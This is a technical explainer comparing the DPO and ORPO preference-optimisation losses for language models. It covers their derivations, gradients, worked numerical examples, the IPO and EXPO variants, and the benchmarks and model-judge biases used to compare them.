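# Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) and Odds-Ratio Preference Optimisation (ORPO): how the losses differ and when to use each

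## Answer probabilities, preference pairs and the tests used

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) and Odds-Ratio Preference Optimisation (ORPO) are two methods of fine-tuning a language model on comparisons between answers. A person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model being trained more likely to write answers like the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which uses two models, and *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) introduced a method that drops one of them. Both methods work offline, on a fixed set of comparisons, and neither needs the separate scoring model or the reinforcement learning that earlier methods used. They differ in the loss, the number that training reduces. Each loss depends on the probability the model assigns to an answer.

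### The probability of an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

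$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, |y| its number of tokens and π the model, which the literature calls the policy.

Every factor is below one, so the product shrinks with each extra token. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.7, a ten-token answer has a total probability of about 0.028 and a twenty-token answer about 0.0008, even though the model is equally confident throughout both. Logarithms turn the product into a sum and give totals of −3.6 and −7.1. A good long answer can therefore have a much lower total than a bad short one.

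Dividing the sum by the number of tokens removes most of the problem. The result is the mean log-probability per token, here −0.357 for both answers, and its exponential is the length-normalised probability:

$$P(y\mid x)=\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big)$$

In the example, P is 0.7 for both. Hong and colleagues built ORPO on P, whereas DPO compares the totals with another model's totals for the same answer. The choice can matter a good deal. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) proposed a related loss that uses the mean log-probability. When they removed the division by length, one model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (a chat test described below) fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model began to produce long, repetitive text.

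### Supervised fine-tuning and what it leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the negative log-probability of the given answer, usually averaged over tokens. SFT turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that replies to requests.

The NLL has no term for a bad answer. The probabilities at each position must sum to one, so raising the right token's probability lowers the others as a group, but the loss does not single out the tokens of an answer that people dislike. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, an open model with 350 million parameters, on only the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset and tracked the log-probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred answers. Both rose, and the dispreferred answers sometimes had the higher log-probability. The test used one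 small model and one dataset, so it shows that the problem exists but not how large it is elsewhere. Consistent with this, Rafailov and colleagues found that further SFT on the preferred summaries of Reddit posts did not significantly improve the SFT model they began with.

A preference pair adds information that SFT lacks by recording which of two answers to a prompt was preferred, though not by how much or why. Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" The chosen answer, written y_w for "winning", is "Blot it, cover it with salt, and rinse it in cold water." The rejected answer, y_l for "losing", is "Red wine is a common cause of stains on cotton." Both are fluent and on topic, so SFT on the chosen answer could easily raise the probability of the rejected one a little too.

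### Rewards, divergence and the older route

The usual bridge from such verdicts to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, the reward r, and that the probability of one answer beating another is the logistic function σ of the difference:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

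Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one raises the higher-reward answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, and the derivation of DPO relies on this. The model simplifies preferences by giving each answer a single score, so it cannot represent circular ones, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Liu and colleagues also note that assuming all annotators have the same tastes tends to skew training towards the majority.

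Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy π_θ and a frozen reference model π_ref, it is the average log-ratio of their probabilities over answers that the policy itself writes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

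The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model is zero when the two assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the divergence during training, so doubling the gain in reward requires about four times the divergence.

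*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the older method, which combines all of this in three steps after an initial round of SFT: collect human comparisons of sampled answers, train a reward model on them under the Bradley-Terry assumption, then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The last step maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the SFT model. This penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text like its training data, and because without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also needs a critic, a model that estimates expected reward. PPO training therefore involves four models, and it samples new answers throughout. DPO has the same objective but uses only the policy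 and the reference model.

### The tests

Comparisons of DPO and ORPO rest largely on six tests.

| Test | Prompts | What the judge compares | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | The model's answer with GPT-4 Turbo's | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | The model's answer with that of GPT-4-0314, an earlier GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
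| MT-Bench | 80, multi-turn | Nothing; each answer gets its own mark | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | 1 to 10 |
| IFEval | 541 | The answer with explicit instructions | A program | Share obeyed |
| HH-RLHF dialogues | Test split | The model's answer with the dataset's chosen answer, or with another method's | GPT-4 or a reward model | Win rate |
| Reddit TL;DR | Test split | The model's summary with a human-written one | GPT-4 | Win rate |

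AlpacaEval 2 uses fairly simple English instructions, and its raw win rate is biased towards long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the correction that most papers now report. The method fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts with three terms: which model wrote the answer, how the two answers differ in length, and how hard the instruction is for the baseline. It then sets the length term to zero and recomputes the win rate. The result estimates how often the model would have won had both answers been equally long.

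Arena-Hard is harder and more technical. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, and used GPT-4 Turbo to filter them for qualities such as specificity and domain knowledge. The judge writes its own solution before grading and sees each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, for a total of 1,000 judgements per model.

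IFEval needs no model judge because its prompts use 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as a minimum of 400 words (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023, *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*). As *GAPO* (2025) explains, prompt-level accuracy counts a prompt as correct only if the answer meets every instruction in it, while instruction-level accuracy counts each instruction separately. Each measure has a strict version and a loose one that allows common variations. Hong and colleagues report the instruction-level loose figure, which is normally the highest of the four. The test checks only form, so a meaningless answer can pass if it is long enough. A harder successor, IFBench, has 58 types of constraint, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026).

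HH-RLHF and TL;DR are mainly training sets, but they are also used as tests. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, holds about 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two model-written replies and a human label. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how crowdworkers marked the more helpful reply in one part of the data and the more harmless reply in another, where they had tried to provoke bad behaviour. TL;DR pairs Reddit posts with summaries. Training and test examples come from the same source, so a high score shows a good fit to that dataset's preferences but is weaker evidence of general ability. On HH-RLHF, Hong and colleagues scored answers with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model they had trained on the same dataset, so any quirks in its labels can carry over into the scores.

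### How far to trust a model judge

GPT-4's verdicts match human ones on MT-Bench more than 80% of the time, according to the benchmark's creators, as cited in *InspectorRAGet* (2024). Agreement drops when the answers are close in quality. In the human study by Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% to 70% of comparisons between DPO and PPO summaries, depending on the wording of its instructions, though people agreed with one another on only 65%. The wording also changed which method won, as GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which was better and 54% when also asked to consider conciseness. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

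*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes three biases in LLM judges, which can favour answers in a particular position, verbose answers and their own answers. Swapping the order of the answers removes much of the position bias. The paper did not prove self-preference, but Li and colleagues later found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters did. This bias probably affects DPO and ORPO about equally when both start from the same base model and use the same data.

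Length is the more serious worry, since two losses can produce answers of different lengths. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. The length correction narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one Llama-3-8B model's length-controlled win rate still varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested. Arena-Hard in its ordinary form makes no correction, and Li and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 44.5 to 53.5 by asking it for more detail. The advantage disappears in their version that controls for length and formatting. If *Judging the Judges* (2026) is right that verbosity bias varies between model families, no single correction can suit every judge.

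Some tests also cannot distinguish similar models. Li and colleagues took 20 well-known models and counted a pair as separated if their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 separated 83.2%, but MT-Bench separated only 22.6%. Those models ranged from Llama-2-70B-Chat to GPT-4 Turbo, and two versions of one small model trained with different methods are likely to score much closer together. In one of Meng and colleagues' set-ups, nine preference-training methods all scored between 6.2 and 6.6 on MT-Bench with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, while their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ran from 20.3% to 32.1%. They said small MT-Bench differences may be due to chance, because the test has 80 questions and each answer gets a single score. A gap of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench is therefore no reason to prefer either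 loss. A lead of one or two points on AlpacaEval 2 is also weak evidence, because even with 805 prompts, a win rate near 25% has a binomial standard error of roughly 1.5 points.

DPO starts from a model already trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and trains it to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one by more than a frozen copy of that model does. ORPO uses no frozen copy and can start from the base model, because its loss is the SFT loss on the chosen answer plus a weighted penalty that grows as the rejected answer becomes more probable relative to the chosen one.

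## The DPO loss and how it is derived

Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective of an older three-step method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and solved it in closed form. The solution gives one best policy for each reward function. They used this relationship to rewrite the usual loss for training a reward model as a loss for the policy itself.

### The derivation

1. Write down the objective. For a reward r, a reference model π_ref and a positive number β, find the policy that achieves

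   $$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This assumes that a single number can score each answer, and that the penalty for moving away from the reference model has the same weight, β, on every prompt.

2. Find the best policy. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β over the policy's own answers. Now define a new distribution that tilts the reference model towards high rewards:

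   $$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise becomes KL(π‖π\*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. This step assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses, but a real network has a fixed architecture and a limited training run.

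3. Solve for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

   $$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

   This is only algebra, but it requires the reference model to give every answer some probability, however small.

4. Put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model, where only the difference between two rewards counts. Both answers have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels:

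   $$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

   Here the derivation assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

5. Fit the policy to the labels. Replace the unknown π\* with the policy in training, π_θ. The scaled log-ratio of an answer is then its implicit reward, written r̂, and training minimises the negative log-probability of the recorded preferences, averaged over the dataset:

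   $$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

   This assumes that the pairs are a fair sample of people's preferences and that training gets close to the minimum.

The cancellation in step 4 makes the method practical because Z(x) sums over every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ answers of exactly ten tokens. Removing Z(x) loses no generality. Rewards that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that each such family of rewards has exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref), which is the form of the implicit reward, with π_θ as π.

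The derivation also suggests that the reference model, π_ref, should be the model that generated the answers in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues used that SFT model when it was available. Otherwise, they ran SFT on the chosen answers and used the resulting model, to reduce the mismatch between π_ref and the data.

### Reading the gradient

The policy starts training as a copy of the reference model, so every implicit reward is initially zero. The loss on every pair is then log 2, or about 0.693, regardless of which answer is more probable under the model.

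Suppose that for the wine-stain pair, the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −20 and the rejected answer −14. Partway through training, the policy gives them −19 and −17. The chosen answer has gained 1 and the rejected answer has lost 3, so the log-ratios differ by 4. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards differ by 0.4 and the loss is 0.513. The policy still gives the rejected answer the higher total probability, but DPO treats the pair as correctly ranked because the loss depends only on how much each log-probability has changed from the reference model.

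The gradient gives the direction in which each pair pushes the model's parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

(An appendix to the paper prints this derivation with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. The version above follows the main text.)

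The σ term is a weight between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 at the start of training and 0.40 for the wine-stain pair above. The weight is 0.95 if the implicit reward ranks a pair wrongly by a margin of 3, and 0.05 if it ranks the pair correctly by the same margin. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly.

The last bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, with the same coefficient on both terms. The loss does not fix the level of either log-probability, so the chosen answer can become less probable during training as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls further.

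The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one without the weight. A log-probability has no lower limit, so training keeps pushing the rejected response's down. On the Reddit summaries, the resulting model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" dozens of times.

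### What β does, and why length matters

In step 1, β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for diverging from the reference model. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers with rewards of 1 and 0. The optimal policy gives the better answer a probability of 73% when β is 1, 88% when β is 0.5 and more than 99.99% when β is 0.1.

The final loss has no separate KL term, so β acts by scaling the log-ratios. The weight on a pair drops to 0.05 once the implicit rewards differ by 3, which requires a difference of 30 between the two log-ratios when β is 0.1, but only 6 when β is 0.5. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model before the gradient shrinks. β also multiplies the whole gradient, but optimisers such as RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, rescale gradients by their recent size, so that effect largely cancels out.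 They set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

A difference of 30 sounds enormous, since it means a probability ratio of about 10¹³. But the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and so is the log-ratio:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Over two answers of 100 tokens each, an average shift of 0.15 per token in opposite directions is enough.

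Standard DPO does not divide this sum by the number of tokens. Long answers have low raw probability under both models, so comparing with the reference model removes most of that disadvantage. Length still affects how much the implicit reward changes during training. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.05, a 100-token answer gains an implicit reward of 0.5 at β = 0.1, while a 400-token answer gains 2. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) remark in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that people commonly apply length normalisation to DPO-like methods without stating it. The same value of β may therefore have quite different effects in different codebases.

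### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. The sentiment task is the cleanest test of the derivation because the true reward was known. GPT-2-large, a small early model from OpenAI, continued the openings of film reviews from the IMDb website. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, formed all six pairs, and used a sentiment classifier to mark the more positive continuation in each pair as chosen. They compared the reward each method achieved with how far it had moved from the reference model. Across 22 training runs, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores.

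For Reddit TL;DR, the researchers began with a version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model, that others had fine-tuned on human-written summaries. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Both figures are for sampling at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. At high temperatures, PPO could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO lost much less. They had hardly tuned DPO's β. On news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

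The dialogue test is harder to interpret. It used single-turn conversations from HH-RLHF and the open base model Pythia-2.8B, which the researchers first fine-tuned on the chosen replies. The paper plots how often each method's replies beat the dataset's chosen replies, but doesn't tabulate these win rates. DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the chosen replies. It roughly matched a method that needs much more compute, which samples 128 replies and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The test had no proper PPO baseline, because the researchers found no prompt or temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat base Pythia. They used the best-of-128 method as a rough stand-in for PPO.

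These experiments showed that DPO was a workable replacement for PPO, and most people first used it that way. The experiments predate ORPO, and DPO has not always outperformed PPO since. Hu and colleagues acknowledge later studies in which methods that sample new answers during training often did better than offline methods.

### When the labels are nearly certain

A theoretical objection came from Google DeepMind. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, looked at what happens to the derivation when people almost always prefer one answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share p of people prefer the first answer, the difference in rewards must be

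$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This grows without limit as p approaches 1. An infinite reward outweighs any finite penalty, so the reference model no longer constrains the policy, whatever the value of β.

The table below works this out for two answers, each with a probability of 0.5 under the reference model. β is 5, the highest value in Rafailov and colleagues' sentiment runs, so the pull towards 0.5 should be strong. The last column shows IPO, the remedy described below.

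| Share preferring the first answer | Difference in rewards | First answer's probability at the DPO optimum | At the IPO optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.569 | 0.515 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.715 | 0.524 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.799 | 0.525 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1 | 0.525 |

The step from 99% to 99.9% moves the DPO optimum by more than eight points, though it hardly changes what people prefer.

This matters in practice even though few real preferences are unanimous, because the loss depends only on the recorded labels. If 80% of people prefer an answer and the dataset holds one person's verdict, the recorded preference is 100% one way or the other. Hu and colleagues point out that public datasets such as HH-RLHF have this form, with two answers and one label for each prompt. On such data, the minimum of the DPO loss does not depend on the reference model for any value of β.

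According to Azar and colleagues, RLHF is partly protected from this because in practice its reward model does not fit the labels perfectly, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty remains effective. DPO lacks this unintended protection because it has no separate reward model.

Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It replaces the log-odds of being preferred, which are unbounded, with the plain probability of being preferred, which cannot exceed 1. Write h for the difference between the two log-ratios, which was 4 in the wine-stain example. With β in place of the paper's symbol τ, and leaving out a constant factor, the loss is

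$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\right],\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The squared loss gives h a finite target. With β at 0.1 the target is 5, and if h goes past 5 the gradient pulls it back. DPO at the same β still gives such a pair a weight of 0.38 and keeps pushing. (β has different units in the two losses, so the table's columns should be compared for how they change from row to row and not for their absolute levels.)

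Azar and colleagues tested the theory on toy problems without a language model. In one, three answers were ranked a over b over c, and the data contained one comparison of each pair. DPO gave all the probability to a at every regularisation strength they tried, whereas IPO stayed close to the reference policy when regularisation was strong.

Although the problem is real, IPO does not necessarily train better models. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with both losses on UltraFeedback, a set of AI-labelled preferences, using the best settings that Meng and colleagues had found for each. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 16.7% for DPO and 13.3% for IPO, a difference of roughly two standard errors. DPO also combined high reward with low divergence in Rafailov and colleagues' sentiment experiment, where the labels were fully deterministic because the continuation with the higher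 classifier score always won. DPO probably avoids the problem in practice because real training never gets near the minimum of the loss. It starts at the reference model, takes small steps and stops after a pass or two through the data. Azar and colleagues themselves mention early stopping as a partial cure.

### The critique of the implicit reward

Hu and colleagues object that both DPO and IPO change the model even on prompts where it needed no change. Both losses depend on the policy only through h, which is zero whenever the policy matches the reference model, however good or bad the reference model is on that prompt. For almost any set of labels, moving h away from zero can reduce the loss further.

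Suppose that on each of two prompts, 70% of people prefer the first of two answers, and that the ideal model would write the answers in that proportion. The reference model is at 50:50 on the first prompt and already at 70:30 on the second. With β at 1, the DPO optimum multiplies the odds of the first answer by 7/3 on both prompts. This moves the model from 50:50 to the ideal 70:30 on the first prompt, but from 70:30 to about 84:16 on the second. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that, for a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO, any setting that improves the model where it was poor must, under mild conditions, also make it worse where it was already ideal.

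The 84:16 split is a fault if answers should appear as often as people prefer them, which keeps variety and gives minority tastes some weight, but it is an improvement if one wants the more popular answer. The objective in step 1 was not designed to produce proportional answers either, since with a very small β its optimum puts almost all the probability on the highest-reward answer. This part of the critique therefore applies to RLHF's goal as much as to DPO's shortcut.

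They also point out that step 2 assumes the policy can take any shape. Early stopping, weight decay and similar constraints break that assumption, so a model trained with DPO in practice is not exactly the one the RLHF objective would select. The same constraints help explain why DPO models still resemble their reference models, even though the theory for single labels doesn't require it.

Hu and colleagues propose EXPO, a method that uses no implicit reward. One version fits the policy's own relative probability of the two answers, π_θ(y_w) / (π_θ(y_w) + π_θ(y_l)), to the labels. A separate term, in effect an SFT loss on answers sampled from the reference model, keeps the policy from drifting. A second version, based on a squared loss, scored 20.3% in the AlpacaEval 2 comparison above, against DPO's 16.7%, but without the length correction both scored 14.6%. This is weak evidence for switching,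 because it is a single comparison by the method's inventors.

Neither objection affects the algebra of the derivation. Steps 2 to 4 hold for any finite reward. Azar and colleagues proved that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even when people's preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are finite and RLHF uses them. Those rewards may not be finite when each pair has only one label. The objections don't affect the gradient either, because it describes what the loss does at each step, wherever training ends up.

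On data with one label per pair, how far the policy moves depends on β but also heavily on the learning rate and the number of training steps, so a value of β means little without them.

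## The ORPO loss and how it is built

Unlike DPO, which was derived by solving an equation, ORPO came from an experiment. In a pilot study with OPT-350M, SFT on only the chosen HH-RLHF replies also made the rejected ones more likely. Hong and colleagues concluded that SFT was still useful because it moved a base model towards dialogue. The rejected replies are dialogue too, which is why they also became more likely.

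Hong and colleagues decided to keep SFT and add a penalty. They drew on unlikelihood training, which earlier researchers had used to stop models repeating themselves. It adds a term to the loss based on 1 − p, where p is the probability of a token the model should avoid, such as one it has just written. Unlikelihood training requires someone to specify the unwanted tokens, but a preference pair already contains an example of what to avoid, so ORPO penalises the rejected answer as a whole. When they repeated the pilot with the finished loss, the rejected answers became less likely during training, while the log-probability of the chosen answers stayed close to its level in the SFT run.

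### From probability to loss

ORPO starts from the length-normalised probability P and turns it into odds:

$$\mathrm{odds}(y\mid x)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{1-P(y\mid x)}$$

A P of 0.5 gives odds of 1, and a P of 0.8 gives odds of 4. Dividing the chosen answer's odds by the rejected answer's gives the odds ratio. Its logarithm is zero when the two answers have the same P and positive when the chosen one has the higher P. The logistic function then turns the log odds ratio into a loss, just as it does with the difference in implicit rewards in DPO:

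$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l\mid x)}\right)=\log\!\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_l\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_w\mid x)}\right)$$

The full loss adds this term, with a weight λ, to the SFT loss on the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}}\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\log P(y_w\mid x)$$

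Suppose the chosen answer in the wine-stain pair has 15 tokens and the rejected answer has 11, and the policy currently gives them log-probabilities of −19 and −17, respectively.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −19 | −17 |
| Mean per token | −1.27 | −1.55 |
| P | 0.282 | 0.213 |
| Odds | 0.392 | 0.271 |

The rejected answer has the higher total, but the chosen answer is longer and so has the higher P. The odds ratio is 1.45, its logarithm is 0.37, and L_OR is 0.525. L_SFT is 1.267. Hong and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for Mistral-7B. With that value, the whole loss is 1.319, and the odds-ratio term makes up about 4% of it.

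The calculation uses no second model. L_OR depends directly on the model's probabilities, so, unlike DPO's loss, it differs from pair to pair even before the first training step. If the model assigned this pair the reference model's log-probabilities, −20 and −14, L_OR would be 0.736.

### A designed loss

Hong and colleagues chose the odds, the logistic function and the sum rather than deriving the loss from a reward objective, and they defended those choices by how the resulting loss behaves. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, note that the odds score, unlike DPO's score, does not come from a reinforcement-learning objective. No formula therefore gives the policy that ORPO should reach for a given reward function. λ only sets the weight of one term relative to the other, and has no meaning comparable to β's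 in the RLHF objective.

Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that P, the length-normalised probability used in ORPO's odds, is not strictly a probability. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5 at every step. The total probabilities of the four possible two-token answers are 0.25 each and sum to 1, but their P values are 0.5 each and sum to 2. So Hong and colleagues' explanation of odds of k, that the model is k times more likely to write the answer than not to write it, is not literally true of odds computed from P. A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.7 per token has ORPO odds of 2.3, yet the model writes it less than 3% of the time. P is better understood as the typical probability the model gives each token in the answer.

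The missing derivation is not a strong argument against ORPO, because DPO's derivation gives little guidance on data with one label per pair. Both methods need experiments to show whether the trained models are good.

### The gradient, and two errors in the paper

Since log odds is log P − log(1 − P), its gradient is the gradient of log P divided by 1 − P. The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z). Writing P_w and P_l for the two answers' values of P, these combine to give

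$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}}=-\delta\left(\frac{\nabla_\theta\log P_w}{1-P_w}-\frac{\nabla_\theta\log P_l}{1-P_l}\right),\qquad \delta=\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^{-1}$$

The weight δ works like the σ term in DPO's gradient. It is 0.5 when the two answers have equal odds, close to 1 when the rejected answer has much higher odds, and close to 0 when the chosen answer does. Log P is a mean over tokens, so length alone does not give an answer a larger update.

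The March 2024 preprint omits the minus sign from this gradient. The error starts in the first line of the appendix derivation, which differentiates log σ instead of −log σ. A second minus sign is missing later, from the gradient of log(1 − P), but the lines after it are consistent with the correct sign. Because of the first error, gradient descent with the printed formula would make the chosen answer less likely and the rejected one more likely. This almost certainly did not affect the experiments, since training software differentiates the loss itself and the log odds ratio rose during Hong and colleagues' runs. Gorbatovski and colleagues give the gradient with the correct sign.

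The other error concerns the factor 1/(1 − P), which grows as P rises. Hong and colleagues write that it amplifies the gradient when P is low, though they describe it correctly in their next sentence, on the chosen answer. The table shows the factor at three values of P. The last two columns show the size of the push on log P, which is the factor times δ, assuming that the other answer in the pair has a P of 0.2.

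| P | Odds | 1/(1 − P) | Upward push if this is the chosen answer | Downward push if this is the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.59 | 1.59 | 0.47 | 1.11 |
| 0.61 | 1.56 | 2.56 | 0.35 | 2.21 |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 10.00 | 0.27 | 9.73 |

Whenever the rejected answer's P is below 0.5, δ shrinks faster than the factor grows as the chosen answer's P rises, so the total push on the chosen answer weakens. In that sense the paper's claim holds for the chosen answer, but because of δ rather than the factor. For the rejected answer, δ and the factor both grow as its P rises, so the factor matters most when the model is very confident in an answer that people rejected.

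The SFT term pushes the chosen answer's log P upwards with a constant strength of 1. With λ at 0.1, a rejected answer with P = 0.90 gets a downward push of 0.97, which is nearly as strong. On the wine-stain pair, the downward push is only 0.05. With a small λ, ORPO is therefore mostly SFT until the model gives a rejected answer a high P.

### The case for odds over a plain probability ratio

A simpler loss would put the log probability ratio, log(P_w/P_l), into the logistic function instead of the log odds ratio. Suppose P is 0.4 for the chosen answer and 0.2 for the rejected one. The log probability ratio is 0.69 and the log odds ratio is 0.98, so the losses are 0.41 and 0.32. To reduce the probability-ratio loss to 0.32 with the chosen answer still at 0.4, training would have to lower the rejected answer from 0.2 to 0.15. The odds-ratio loss therefore reaches the same value with a smaller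 gap between the two probabilities.

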